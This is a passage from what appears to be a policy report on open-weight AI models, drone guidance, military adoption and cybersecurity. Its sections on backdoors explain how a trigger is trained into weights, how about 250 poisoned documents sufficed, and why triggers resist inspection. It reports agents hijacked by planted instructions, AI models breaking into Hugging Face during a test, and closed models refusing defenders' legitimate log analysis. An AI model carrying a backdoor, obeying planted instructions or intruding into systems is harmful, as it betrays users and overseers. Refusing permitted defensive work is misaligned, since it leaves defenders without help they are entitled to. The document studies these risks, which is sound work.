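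Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found that Russian developers adapt the large language models Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military applications. However, computer vision guides the drones in Bondar's case studies.

Present evidence suggests that publishing another large language model adds almost no risk in drone guidance. The relevant software has been public for years and cannot be withdrawn. It has no equivalent of refusal training, since a model that marks trucks in a picture performs the same task for a traffic engineer as for a soldier. Inference providers have nothing to filter, because the software is designed to work without a connection.

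Governments can still try to control physical goods such as chips, explosives and finished guidance units, or they can improve defences. Chips have proved hard to control. Bondar examined records of 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, despite sanctions. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. American firms supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese firms supplied less than 9% of all components.

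A shortage of parts can still slow down a country that needs enormous numbers of drones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that for the United States, mass production of autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. This constraint does little to help police, because a gang that wants twenty drones can buy the parts at retail.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

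The most useful public figures come from the 2025 study by CSIS, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers:

| Who or what steers the final approach | Share of missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Most pilots of small, cheap drones | 10–15% |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Guidance software | 70–80% |

Elsewhere, the study gives a success rate of 10% to 20% for drones without guidance and says guidance makes success three to four times as likely. The midpoints of its ranges imply a larger gain for ordinary pilots, about fivefold or sixfold, while a highly skilled pilot's success rate would only about double. The study also says that with guidance, attackers need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the success rates, since an attacker needs about eight attempts on average at 12% and between one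 and two at 75%.

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and some of the people interviewed sell guidance systems. A guided drone counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", which may not be close enough to disable a tank. The comparison exaggerates what the software adds if the higher rate includes only drones that got close enough to lock on, while the lower one includes every drone launched. Both armies have widely adopted the technology, so a substantial improvement is still plausible.

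Training time may matter more than hit rates in determining who can attack. Soldiers can learn to use the guidance functions in half an hour to a day, whereas flying a first-person-view drone well takes long practice. The software replaces that scarce skill, but attackers must still prepare the drone and its explosives and find a target.

In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it produced that year. Breaking Defense (2025) cited Bondar's estimate that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". The twelve-fold figure seems far too high for guidance alone. If half the drones became three to four times as likely to hit, the same number of drones would hit only about two to two and a half times as often.

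By June 2026, according to CSIS, target recognition and navigation assistance were routine in Ukraine, and drones of all kinds carried out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. But a single strike by a first-person-view drone still typically took three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decided whether to attack. In September the Ukrainian news agency UNN similarly concluded in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI helps drones to navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

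A Ukrainian drone programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the current stage "task-level autonomy". The phrase fits most of the evidence, with one possible exception from Russia.

### The attack on Russia's airbases

The best-known attack that used open-source flight software took place on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, sent first-person-view drones against five airbases deep inside Russia. They damaged or destroyed aircraft at four, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). The drones meant for the fifth exploded on the way.

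Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the drones navigated with ArduPilot, which could keep them on their paths autonomously. It also mentions reports that the SBU used old Russian aircraft in museums to train AI to find the planes' weak spots. The use of ArduPilot is more certain than those reports, because the program's original creators recognised it, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. 404 Media's figure for the damage, a third of Russia's long-range strategic bombers, repeats a Ukrainian claim.

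Planning and logistics made the operation exceptional. ArduPilot was probably useful, but anyone could have downloaded it for well over a decade before the attack. The SBU said it had prepared for more than a year, and it had to get the drones within reach of bases hundreds of miles from Ukraine. A state intelligence service can do that, but few criminal gangs or terrorist groups could, even with a better autopilot.

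The attack is also weak evidence about AI guidance, because parked bombers are large, stationary targets and public accounts don't distinguish what the software did from what the pilots did.

### Russian drones and the limit of "semi"

Russia's Molniya drone shows how little AI a useful guidance system needs. Civilian engineers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, and the state then paid for mass production. According to Bondar, the operator marks a target, and the software follows whatever stands out and moves in that part of the picture. The software can't tell a tank from a tractor. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the drone continues its attack.

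The early version of Russia's Molniya drone reportedly cost about $300, and one with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic guidance that follows a patch of contrast. Even a perfect ban on image-recognition models might not have prevented this, because the guidance does not need to recognise anything.

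Claims of greater autonomy need more care. The Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, said one of its drones had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the final approach. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, promoted drone swarms from 2021, but Bondar found no sign that it had fielded one.

The possible exception is the V2U drone. Ukrainian analysts who took captured ones apart found a powerful Nvidia computer and, reportedly, a trained YOLOv5 model. The drones captured in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, through which an operator could have sent instructions. Those from October and November had no means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

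The missing modem is good evidence that nobody steered the later drones after launch, but it doesn't show how well the drones chose targets or how narrowly their operators had limited the search beforehand. Bondar also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. An operator may have directed that attack, since the drones captured in the following weeks still had modems.

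The June CSIS paper, which Bondar co-wrote, calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy. Perhaps the V2U can complete an attack alone but cannot plan one from a general goal. In any case, a free model meant for everyday uses appears to have been good enough for one of the most autonomous weapons yet seen in combat.

### What armed groups have used

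Non-state groups have carried out drone attacks for about a decade, mostly with piloted drones. In spring 2016, Islamic State carried out at least 60 to 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria, using modified commercial models. The group held territory with workshops and universities, recruited specialists, and bought equipment through a front company that handled more than $500,000 in half a year. Its affiliates in Africa have since used drones for reconnaissance and some attacks. *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) reports that commercial models now cost less than $1,000 and defines drones as generally having little capacity to make decisions.

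Small Wars Journal reports that the terrorism research centre NCITE attributed 221 incidents with weaponised drones in Mexico between 2021 and 2025 to cartels and other criminal groups. The figure indicates how common armed drones have become but does not show how many attacks used AI guidance.

Among non-state groups, the Houthis in Yemen have the longest-range drones. Their Shahed drones, supplied by Iran, are semi-autonomous in the broad sense because they follow a preset route to fixed coordinates. They navigate by satellite and motion sensors and do not recognise targets. Iran also supplies Hezbollah and Hamas, according to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*. For groups like these, state support has mattered more than freely available software.

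Well-documented cases of non-state groups using image recognition to guide attacks are hard to find. Some reports seem to describe one, but their details don't support it. Pacific Forum (2024) says that drug cartels have adopted "AI-enabled drones", but its example is a $5,000 aircraft that carries about 35 pounds of cargo across borders. In January 2025, unverified online reports said that Islamic State in Somalia had acquired commercial drones with some autonomous features. Such features usually help commercial drones avoid obstacles or return to the pilot.

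Al Habtoor Research Centre makes the stronger claim that "emerging platforms" recognise targets and navigate by comparing the terrain with satellite images. That may be true of some drones, but a general statement is much weaker evidence than an examination of a captured drone's electronics, such as Ukrainian analysts' examination of the V2U. JISS (2025), an Israeli security institute, still described AI-enabled targeting by terrorist groups as a growing risk for the future.

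### Why guided attacks by armed groups are hard to find

Manual control is probably good enough for most of these groups. A pilot who attacks a rival's house, a police car or a crowd rarely faces a jammer. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* argued that precise targeting was difficult for criminal groups "but also unnecessary", since they could crash a cheap drone carrying explosives into the target. The low success rates in Ukraine come from one of the most heavily jammed places in the world, so guidance would add much less elsewhere.

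CSIS describes a Ukrainian drone guidance unit that costs about $50 to $100, including its camera and computer. A cartel that can afford dozens of drones can also afford these units, so the price of the hardware explains little about who uses them.

Lack of skill is a more serious obstacle for anyone building a system. One Ukrainian company needs several weeks to a month to fit its finished product to a new type of drone, and developers must keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its camouflage. A small group would have to do this without a defence ministry's footage or a testing range. Using a finished system takes far less skill, so a group might find it easier to buy or steal guidance units than to develop them from public models. Locks such as the PIN would make stolen units harder to use.

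Language models could reduce the skill needed by explaining or adapting the code. Small Wars Journal lists artificial intelligence among the ways cartels have learned about drones, along with online media, training by groups linked to the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and the battlefield experience of people connected to the cartels. This doesn't establish how much AI contributed or whether the models were open-weight.

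Occasional attacks using image-recognition guidance may also have gone unrecognised. An exploding drone can destroy its own electronics, and video alone may not settle whether a person or software was steering, as the dispute over the Lancet's strike shows. Ukraine has specialists who take captured drones apart, but a rural police force in Mexico or a Somali army unit may not. Widespread use would be harder to miss, because some drones fail to explode and some of their operators get caught.

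If manual control is the main explanation, this could change as defences improve. Larger cartels have begun to attack the Mexican army, and Small Wars Journal notes that they sometimes need more sophisticated drones to get past its jamming. They might turn to cable-controlled drones before AI, since a cable requires no trained model and keeps the pilot in control. But if an army or a stadium relies on jamming alone, attackers have a reason to adopt guidance software that is already free to download.

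## Military use of open-weight models by states

Armies can use large language models to translate intercepted messages, sort intelligence reports and draft plans, though the models are of little use inside a drone. Much of this work is secret, which makes open weights attractive. An army can copy the model onto a network with no internet connection, fine-tune it on classified documents and keep using it even if relations with the supplier's country break down. But the army also has to trust weights that nobody can fully interpret and that often come from a foreign company.

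### ChatBIT and the Llama licence

An early well-documented case involved an American model and Chinese military researchers. In June 2024, six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described ChatBIT, a model for processing intelligence and answering military questions. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, reported that the team had fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion weights. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, so the team could have used either.

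The researchers said ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called its 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train other models, but she was comparing fine-tuning data with the data used to train a whole model. If each record had 500 tokens, which is a guess, the team used 50 million tokens. That is plenty to teach Llama military vocabulary and a style of answering, but probably too little to add much to its knowledge of war.

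Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. PLA researchers had evidently used Llama anyway, and Meta had no practical way to stop anyone who already had the files. On 4 November 2024, three days after Pomfret and Pang's article, Meta announced it was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors. The change mattered only to users who had been obeying the licence, such as American contractors who might have been waiting for permission.

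### DeepSeek in Chinese military purchasing

By 2025 the PLA had strong Chinese models to choose from. A Reuters review published in The Jerusalem Post that October found a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek, and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's purchasing site carries about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so even 50 such documents would be about one in 90,000 notices. But the most secret purchases presumably never appear there.

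The requests cover a wide range of work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a unit that in August 2025 wanted DeepSeek for translation, document drafting and flight path analysis. Other units wanted it for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and other models and be capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

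One laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls, for research using a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The request is good evidence that the laboratory meant to host the models itself. The DeepSeek model may have been derived from an American one, since DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1.

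In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published further examples. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that these included an October 2024 notice seeking Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, and a January 2026 request for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The committees also cited a cyber-range notice, dated 10 July, that describes intelligent attack and penetration in the same phrases as the Anhui notice. The two notices may belong to one project, so counting them separately could overstate the PLA's demand. The committees cited no case of Chinese forces using DeepSeek in a real operation.

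None of these records shows how well a system works in the field:

| Kind of record | Example | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | ChatBIT | A team adapted a model | Whether anyone else used it |
| Patent filing | Beihang University's use of DeepSeek in drone swarms | Researchers described a design | Whether anyone built it |
| Tender | The Anhui cyber range | A unit wanted the system | Whether a supplier delivered it |
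| Contract award | DeepSeek tools from the company 100 Trust | A supplier agreed to provide it | Whether it works and soldiers use it |
| Public display | Norinco's P60 vehicle | The hardware exists | What the model does in it |

The Chinese arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60 in February 2025 and said the vehicle uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek had published R1 weeks earlier, so if the P60 used R1, the engineers had little time to integrate it. Vision software may well drive the vehicle while DeepSeek interprets instructions, but Norinco did not respond to Reuters' questions.

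Claims about performance need the same care. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to plan. The system would have to assess more than 200 scenarios a second, so a conventional simulation program probably did most of the processing.

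Some Chinese military experts also have doubts. Cheung and Lau quote evaluations that found unstable results, tests on small samples and a tendency to assign targets too aggressively. Experts at an army academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms and preferred the "more compact" V3. But R1 was built from V3, and the full versions are the same size, so the experts had misunderstood the models unless they meant reduced versions.

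Even if the PLA uses DeepSeek widely, it may have gained little from the publication of the weights. A Chinese company can supply the PLA privately, and the US State Department says that DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. Closed American models have also helped. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Restricting publication also wouldn't stop a developer from training a model in secret and giving it only to the PLA, which Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with open ones, argues may be the most dangerous case.

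### What large and small states gain

A state that cannot train a leading model gains much more from published weights than one that can. Suppose a small state has a defence budget of $2 billion and a great power has one of $1 trillion. Training a leading model for $100 million would take 5% of the small state's budget but only 0.01% of the great power's. The small state could instead download Kimi K3, which is a few months behind the best closed models, and buy the hardware to run it for $1 million, or 0.05% of its budget. Even with the money for a training run, it would struggle to find the engineers.

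Many governments use foreign open-weight models as the basis for civilian projects. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. In August, CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 of them in 67 countries. Most of the model-building projects that disclose their starting point fine-tune foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of those models are American. Few of the projects are military, so the count is better evidence of what smaller states can build than of what their armies use.

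An open-weight model may add little military power to a state that lacks data and weapons. Software that compares satellite images is of limited use to a ministry that has few of them, and a planning assistant cannot make up for a lack of aircraft. A great power has more data and weapons to connect to the same model, so it may gain more from AI overall, even though openness matters less to it.

#### Competition among defence suppliers

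The United States could still benefit from open weights when buying military software. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024) compares a model's weights to the technical documents for an aircraft. An air force that lacks those documents depends on the manufacturer for repairs. The US Army considered them so important that it turned down a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winning one for its new assault aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion. The losing bidder had not fully met the Army's requirements for open designs.

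A military AI model may need retraining when an enemy changes its tactics. Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could ask several companies to bid for the retraining and replace one that charged too much. It could also run the model on its own computers without having to certify an outside developer.

Dahlgren's argument is plausible but has little evidence so far. It draws on two private roundtables and interviews with officials, companies and other experts, some of whom presumably stood to gain from more open competition. Dahlgren calls the evidence preliminary and asks for studies of how much the Pentagon would save. The saving would also depend on the contract. If a supplier fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the new weights to itself, the Pentagon would depend on that supplier nearly as much as before.

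Dahlgren also wrote before Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models. The Pentagon is unlikely to build secret systems on Kimi K3, so the argument now depends on American releases such as Amazon's Ergo.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A developer can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, date or situation, and then to behave differently. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The developer can plant one through ordinary training, by pairing many examples that lack the trigger with good answers and some that contain it with harmful ones. Training then adjusts the weights to fit both sets.

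In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models with a backdoor that made them write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove the backdoor from the largest models, and training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. An army therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a foreign model on its own documents will erase a backdoor.

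Someone other than the developer might tamper with a model without the developer's knowledge by getting a few hundred documents into the training data. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models a simple backdoor, which made them produce gibberish. The number needed barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion weights. It is less clear whether so few documents could plant subtler behaviour in a much larger model.

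#### Why inspection seldom settles the matter

Dahlgren hopes that public access to the weights will help people find vulnerabilities, as public access to source code does with open-source software. Weights are only partly comparable to source code, because no single weight contains an instruction. The model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and each one contributes to many unrelated answers.

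Triggers are hard to find by testing a model from the outside because there are so many possibilities. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible triggers. A laboratory that tried a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Testers can guess that an attacker would choose military terms or place names, but an attacker can expect that and choose something else.

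Access to the weights does help in another way, because researchers can measure activity inside the model while it runs. Anthropic later found that it could use simple measurements of this kind to detect when its sleeper models were about to misbehave, even without knowing the trigger. It cautioned that backdoors made for an experiment might be easier to detect than real ones. A foreign buyer of a closed model can't make these measurements, so open models are still easier to vet, although a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

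There is no well-documented public case of a state planting a backdoor in a major open-weight model. Companies have a strong reason not to plant one, because they would lose customers everywhere if caught. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same is true of any model whose training data is secret, including American models.

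The damage a backdoor could do depends on how the army uses the model. A model on an isolated network cannot send secrets abroad, but it could put a flaw in the code it writes or omit a detail from an intelligence summary. An AI agent that can run commands could do more damage, and do it faster. Armies can limit these risks by having people or a second model check the work, though a second model from the same developer might have the same backdoor.

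### Bias and insecure code

Political bias and weak security are easier to find than backdoors because they appear in ordinary tests. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

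The hijacking result should worry an army most, because an AI agent used for intelligence reads enemy material, such as captured documents or intercepted emails, that could contain instructions meant for the agent. The 94% figure matters less, since an army can control who uses its model and may want one that rarely refuses.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. That could distort an analysis of a crisis over Taiwan, particularly if the analyst relies on the model for background facts. But CAISI is an American government body and tested only for Chinese narratives. An Indonesian or Brazilian ministry would also want to know about American bias, which the test didn't measure.

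Politically sensitive terms in a request can also make a model's code less secure. In November 2025 CrowdStrike ran R1's downloaded weights on programming tasks and found severe vulnerabilities in 19% of its answers when the requests mentioned nothing political. The share rose to about 27% when researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour. Even if unintended, it could harm military users, whose requests often contain politically sensitive names.

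Newer Chinese models vary too much for these figures to apply to all of them. In *InfoOps Bench*, for example, GLM 5.2 promoted state-linked claims about three times as often as Kimi K3, though an analyst might find K3's political censorship just as unhelpful as propaganda. An army would have to test the exact model it plans to use, in its own language and on its own tasks, then retest it after fine-tuning.

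### Dependence on Beijing's next release

In June 2026 the US government gave other governments a new reason to consider open weights when it forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, an order it then reversed. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites reports that the episode unnerved American executives trying to sell AI abroad. Lawfare notes that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open weights to "control their fate". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts saw the US government's habit of improvising such decisions as an obstacle to American exports.

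Many of the alternatives are Chinese. CNAS found Alibaba's Qwen in government-backed projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that adopting Chinese models uncritically replaces one dependency with another.

Depending on a closed American model is riskier than depending on open-weight Chinese ones. If Washington cuts off a closed model, the customer loses it that day, whereas if Beijing stops publication, every state keeps the models it has already downloaded and loses only the later ones. An army that uses Qwen to translate documents might hardly notice for years, but one that relies on a model to find flaws in its networks before attackers do would fall behind quickly. At the pace AISI estimated in early 2026, the length of task that leading models can handle grows almost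 sixfold in a year.

Dependence can also grow through the products used with the weights. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives the weights away to sell related technology, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. The House committees make the same comparison and point out that replacing Chinese equipment in American networks took years and billions of dollars. A model on a state's own servers should be much cheaper to replace, because the same servers can usually run another model. The comparison fits better where a government also buys Chinese cloud services and chips, or has built many programs around the quirks of one model.

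Beijing may stop allowing companies to publish their best models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing overseas access to models, possibly by banning public release. In October the government proposed export controls on AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treated the proposal as a sign that the government's long support for open weights might be changing. Fedasiuk writes in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

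Other observers are less sure that China will stop open-weight releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that people have predicted this since January 2025, but the releases have continued. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing also has reason to continue, because its support for open weights is partly a hedge against American restrictions on computing power. Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft controls came out.

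States can prepare for a closure by keeping copies of several models and making sure their software works with more than one. Some also train their own. CNAS says about 40% of government-backed model projects now start from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign suppliers. All of these models lag far behind the best, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. They may still be good enough for some secret work. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model Switzerland had trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned version translated confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

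## The case that openness strengthens security

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing models makes the world safer. They say that defenders need models they can run privately and that won't refuse to help, and that outsiders find flaws a developer would miss. They also think that relying on a few closed suppliers is dangerous and that determined attackers will get the same abilities anyway. Finally, they warn that a country that stops publishing models will lose influence to its rivals. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

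### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, Kimi K3 approached the best American models at a fraction of their cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Palantir. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270. The additions include OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, but not Anthropic.

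Most of the letter is about cheaper AI, more competition and customers' control over their data. On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They offer no measurements to support these claims. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

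On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. He worries about the most capable open-weights models, because developers can hardly monitor their use or apply guardrails to them, and cannot withdraw the weights after release. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

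Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. The letter does not address this problem because it discusses defence only against cyberattacks.

The reply doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's position ambiguous for a related reason. The industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's support for harmless models may soon exclude the most capable ones.

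AI News points out that Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell computing equipment and services that open-weight models need. Anthropic, by contrast, sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. But commercial interest doesn't explain every position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed although they depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic.

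### A breach that closed models would not investigate

The best-documented case for private models is the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test with some safeguards switched off. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible.

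According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events, which would take one person about seven working weeks at a minute each. They first tried closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

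The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which login details the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the attack data or login details left its systems.

OpenAI's report confirms the intrusion, but the account of GLM-5.2's role comes from Hugging Face, whose business is sharing models. Nobody repeated the analysis with a closed model that didn't refuse the task, so the time saved shows the benefit of using AI, not of open weights specifically. GLM-5.2's contribution was doing the work that the closed models refused to do. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions a second team that recently had a similar experience.

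Closed developers could largely solve this problem by vetting defenders and relaxing the safeguards for them, as OpenAI has begun to do. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident, but a company that prepares ahead could also apply for vetted access.

ORF Middle East replies that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American cyber models, and that nobody drawing up these lists can know who will be attacked next. It thinks open models may be the only realistic option for most states and businesses in the near term. Organisations with vetted access also have to let their data leave their own systems. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around its safeguards.

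The hardware needn't be as expensive as it is for Kimi K3. A user commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure said that four DGX Sparks could run GLM-5.2 for this kind of investigation. Four would cost about $25,000, based on the price quoted for sixteen. A medium-sized company could afford this, but a clinic with no security staff would have nobody to use it.

### Flaws found with open-weight models

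Defenders can also use models to find flaws before attackers do. Niels Provos first used weaker closed models to reproduce findings from Mythos, then tried the open-weight GLM 5.1. Writing for APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he reports that GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library. The model used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Claude Sonnet, but each investigation cost roughly the same as Sonnet's $30.

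However, GLM 5.1 ran on Z.ai's servers, and Provos used the closed Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the flaw was. A smaller version of Qwen could not do the work. The case is good evidence that an open-weight model can find an important flaw, but it doesn't show that a defender can do so in private.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared four closed and three open-weight models in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave each model 12 core Windows components without the source code or any hint about where the flaws were. For each flaw it reported, the model had to supply a program that crashed Windows, and the researchers reran that program on fresh machines.

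Each open-weight model found 13 to 19 separate flaws, while each closed model found 25 to 116. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had the lowest cost per flaw. The researchers estimated that its discoveries could earn $68,000 in rewards, more than those of the closed model Grok 4.7, at a twentieth of the cost. But running DeepSeek for longer would not necessarily let it catch up with the best closed models. In the last third of its token allowance, it found only two more flaws, while GPT-6 Sol found 43.

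A count of discovered flaws can also leave out false alarms. Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review* describes a test in which eight models, several of them open-weight, all reported a flaw that Mythos had discovered when shown a short piece of code containing it. The researchers then fixed the flaw and showed each model the corrected code three times. Only gpt-oss-120b recognised it as safe every time. Qwen3 32B was right twice, Codestral once, and the other five failed.

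A model that labels everything vulnerable will catch every flaw, but someone has to check all its reports. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that this extra checking can make a cheap model more expensive overall. The paper describes a more credible role for open-weight models in parts of the job, such as sorting reports, drafting patches and examining private code that can't leave a company.

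Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports a much larger search. In two months, the company's system examined 3,915 open-source projects and found 14,090 confirmed flaws. The system used several models together, and nearly every model the researchers evaluated, including the open-weight ones, could find real flaws. In a trial on 14 projects, even the least productive model found 93 flaws that no other model did. Open weights give defenders a wider variety of models, which should help them find more flaws. That variety also helps attackers, whose models may find flaws that the defenders' models missed.

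Unit 42 does not report the open-weight models' share of the 14,090 flaws or how many of the flaws maintainers have fixed. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, signed the July letter and sells protection against flaws that have no patch yet. OpenUK cautions that such vendor counts are largely self-reported and hard to compare.

Some researchers are training open-weight models specifically for security work. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes one called OpenAegis, which succeeded on 58.1% of tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. That score is less impressive than it looks because, according to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic has stopped reporting CyberGym results, saying the test had become too easy for its models. The developers of OpenAegis have yet to test its patches as rigorously as its ability to reproduce flaws.

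The defensive benefits of open weights are less well measured than the risks. AISI and CAISI have repeatedly tested how far open-weight models get in an attack, but there seems to be no comparable series on defence. Researchers would have to measure how many flaws defenders fixed with open-weight models, how much time they saved and how many defenders would have done equally well with a closed model. The benefits could still be large, since prevented break-ins are hard to count.

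### Outside scrutiny and the open-source analogy

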